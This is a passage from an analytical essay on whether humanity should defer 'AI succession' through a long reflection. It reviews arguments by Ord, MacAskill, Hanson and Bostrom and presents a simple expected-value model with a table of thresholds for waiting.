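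MacAskill has suggested longer periods. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews from 2018 in which he imagines perhaps ten billion people working on moral questions for 10,000 years, or "a million years or something". He compared this to a person choosing a career. If civilisation could last for billions of years, 10,000 years of reflection is like the person thinking for a few minutes before choosing. MacAskill hoped that people with different values would converge on a goal. If they could not, they might compromise by letting different parts of civilisation pursue different goals.

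According to Ord, the result should be a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not the outcome of a political fight that stops when one side has the most power. Such a consensus is even harder to establish than the one scientists once required for heritable genome editing, because some of the people whose agreement matters have not been born.

Ord and MacAskill seem to have had different halts in mind. In a 2026 discussion of Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord wrote that he had pictured the reflection, which would ideally last thousands of years, as coming before superintelligence, and that he thought MacAskill had too. But in 2018 MacAskill had already described an economy run by obedient AI systems that supply philosophical arguments while humans make the judgements. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he presents the long reflection as one version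 of a society to aim for during the transition to superintelligence. Ord's version would need a development halt, while MacAskill's looks more like a handover halt. MacAskill also considered letting decisions pass gradually from humans to AI over a very long time, which could itself amount to succession, though slow and with human consent.

AI could shorten the process. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a blog post that defends Ord's basic idea, argues that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. A deferral of a few years would be far easier to maintain. But this option requires the advanced AI that a development halt forbids. That AI would also be advising people on whether AI should inherit their authority, so they would need a way to check its advice without relying on the AI itself.

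### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argued that a long reflection would need institutions that might never let it end. In his account, many small choices in ordinary life push in the same direction and within decades add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

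People would then get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the arrangement might continue forever. Hanson also quotes the blogger Felix Stocker, who wondered why people who had managed to cooperate on philosophy for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

Ord replied in the 2026 discussion that Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They meant to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and only until people judged the risk low enough. Ord also does not want a formal structure for the process. *The Precipice* supports his reply, since it states that life and progress in most areas would continue. Still, Hanson's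 reading is understandable, because MacAskill had talked about ten billion people spending 10,000 years on the question.

The reply weakens Hanson's claim about world government, because controlling a few technologies takes less power than controlling all lasting change. It does much less to answer the worry about vetoes. Ord has suggested protecting humanity against irreversible mistakes by delaying its ability to choose them, or by requiring a large supermajority, as constitutions do. That is a sensible precaution against a rash decision, but it is also the arrangement Hanson fears, because a minority could keep the deferral going, as a minority can at the International Whaling Commission. Having no formal structure would not solve the problem either, because nobody would have the authority to declare the reflection finished.

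Others accept that the reflection might never end and defend it anyway. A participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argued that even an endless reflection would be better than AI destroying humanity, or than economic competition reshaping emulated human minds until little of present human values remained. They also pointed out that most of human history was fairly static, so people seem well adapted to a static society. That makes the reflection sound more bearable, but also makes Hanson's prediction more plausible. A participant who appears to be Hanson replied that an unconstrained "Age of Em", an economy of emulated minds and the subject of a book by Hanson, would be better than an eternal reflection. Much of this disagreement is about which futures are worth having, so better institutions would not resolve it.

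Dai worries that people could end the reflection too soon, wrongly believing they have found the answer, because they are overconfident about their philosophical ability and easy to manipulate. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

History offers little guidance on periods this long. The oldest of the sixteen spells has lasted 65 years, and those that passed fifteen years ended at a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year. If that rate held, a deferral that had survived its first fifteen years would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting another century, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. However, the rate rests on a single ending, so its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 2.8 per cent a year, and the chance of lasting another century could be anywhere from 6 to 99 per cent. Also, none of those restraints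 had a world government behind it. The estimate does suggest that a reflection meant to last thousands of years could easily fail by ending early, even if restraints that survive for decades look almost permanent.

### A simple model of waiting

A simple calculation shows how much the risk that a deferral becomes permanent should matter. Suppose humanity can allow succession now or defer it, and that continued human control has a value of zero, a good succession a value of G and a bad one a value of −L. Let p be the chance that succession would be good.

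A deferral can turn out in three ways. With probability h it hardens, and humans keep control forever. With probability b it breaks down before people have settled the question, and succession happens with the same chance of being good as it has now. Otherwise reflection finds the truth, and people allow succession only if it would be good. The expected values are:

- Acting now: pG − (1 − p)L
- Waiting: (1 − h − b)pG + b[pG − (1 − p)L]

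Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

h·p·G < (1 − b)(1 − p)L.

The left side is the expected loss from good successions that a hardened deferral prevents, and the right side is the expected gain from avoiding bad ones. Because a hardened deferral also prevents bad successions, hardening is not a complete loss even for someone who hopes succession will be good.

The table gives the highest chance of a deferral becoming a lasting prohibition at which waiting is still the better choice. It assumes that a bad succession is as bad as a good one is good (G = L).

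| Chance that succession is good (p) | No chance of breakdown (b = 0) | Even chance of breakdown (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any | Any |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Someone who thinks AI succession is as likely to be bad as good should wait if there is any chance that reflection will finish, but someone who is 90 per cent confident that it would be good should wait only if the chance of the deferral becoming permanent is below about 11 per cent.

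Whether to wait depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. If a bad succession would be ten times as bad as a good one would be good, someone who is 90 per cent confident of a good one should wait, however likely the deferral is to become a lasting prohibition. If a good succession would be ten times as good as a bad one would be bad, even someone who is 50 per cent confident should wait only if the chance of a lasting prohibition is below 10 per cent.

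### Costs, errors and worse breakdowns

The model leaves out the harm done by delay. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and hopes that superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years. When he allows safety to improve over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

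These results count only the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue this is the correct stance. The results also concern superintelligence, which people could have without succession. A handover halt would still allow AI to cure diseases, so it would avoid much of the loss from delay, while a development halt would avoid none of it. In the model, a loss from delay equal to 5 per cent of G would cut the 11 per cent threshold to about 6 per cent.

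Someone who gives future generations equal weight may think delay does almost no harm. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* objects that this assumes the civilisation at the end of the delay would be as valuable as one that started now. If human values are fragile enough for people to worry about giving AI the wrong ones, they could also change a great deal over a million years. This is a good objection to very long deferrals, but a weaker one to a deferral of a century.

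Reflection could also reach the wrong answer. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* commented that each step of an argument can go wrong, so people who reason for a long time without testing their ideas against the world tend to make large mistakes. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum essay, argues that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

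Even a small error rate in reflection lowers the threshold. Suppose reflection gives the wrong verdict 5 per cent of the time, whether succession would be good or bad. With p = 0.9, G = L and no breakdown, the threshold falls from 11 to about 6 per cent. If reflection is wrong 10 per cent of the time, waiting is never the better choice, even with no risk of hardening. A person who began 90 per cent confident that succession would be good should move only to even odds after an unfavourable verdict, and so has no reason to change course. A long inquiry is worth having only if its chance of being right is higher than the confidence people started with.

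A deferral that breaks down would probably lead to a worse succession than one that people chose. A hurried government might break it, or a company that hid its work from anyone who could check it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of breakdown, and a succession after a breakdown is only 50 per cent likely to be good. For someone who otherwise puts the chance of a good succession at 90 per cent, the threshold for hardening drops from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a related point about keeping options open for later generations. He argues that if careful and compassionate people are in charge, they will already have avoided most bad futures, and that the greater danger is events passing a point of no return before such people can decide anything.

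The model leaves out one reason to wait. It treats p as a fixed fact for people to discover, but they could also use the time to build AI that would make a better successor. A deferral might then turn some bad successions into good ones.

The model also depends on everyone agreeing about what is good. Someone who wants humans to continue, however admirable their successors would be, would put G at zero or below and so lose nothing from hardening. A successionist who thinks G is enormous and p is close to one would find almost any chance of hardening too high. But some successionists care what kind of AI takes over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some of them explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, and for them a cruel successor would be a disaster too.

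### Is deferral a choice for humanity?

Supporters can present deferral as neutral because it leaves the decision to people who will know more. A successionist could reply that if the deferral will probably harden, voting for it means choosing humanity without admitting it. In the model, this objection is right if hardening is certain. Waiting then beats acting now only when pG is less than (1 − p)L, that is, when succession already has a negative expected value, so reflection adds nothing and the deferral is a decision against succession.

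A deferral that is likely, but not certain, to become permanent is still easier to reverse than succession. People who decide they have waited too long can change course, even if doing so requires an unusually large majority. They probably couldn't take back authority they had handed to far more capable AI, and they certainly couldn't if humans had gone extinct. This is a strong reason to wait, but it loses most of its force if a permanent minority can always block an end to the deferral.

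The loss from a hardened deferral also depends on whether it ever ends. In the model, a hardened deferral forfeits all of G, but the lasting moratoria are only decades old. A deferral that ended three hundred years too late would forfeit only three hundred years of a good succession. That is a tiny fraction of the future for someone who expects civilisation to last millions of years, but for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, it is about as bad as a permanent deferral. Even so, a handover halt could still give those people most of the medical benefits of AI.

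Waiting favours humanity, because humans have the votes and keep their position if nobody acts, so it is not neutral. For most people who are unsure about succession, it still leaves more options open, since the historical evidence that moratoria become permanent bans is much weaker than the evidence that they become bans lasting decades. The successionist's complaint is strongest from someone who has good grounds for confidence that succession would go well and who faces a deferral that a small minority could prolong indefinitely. That person can reasonably regard a vote to wait as a vote against succession. Someone who thinks succession is as likely to go badly as well, and that a bad succession would be at least as bad as a good one would be good, has little reason to see it that way.
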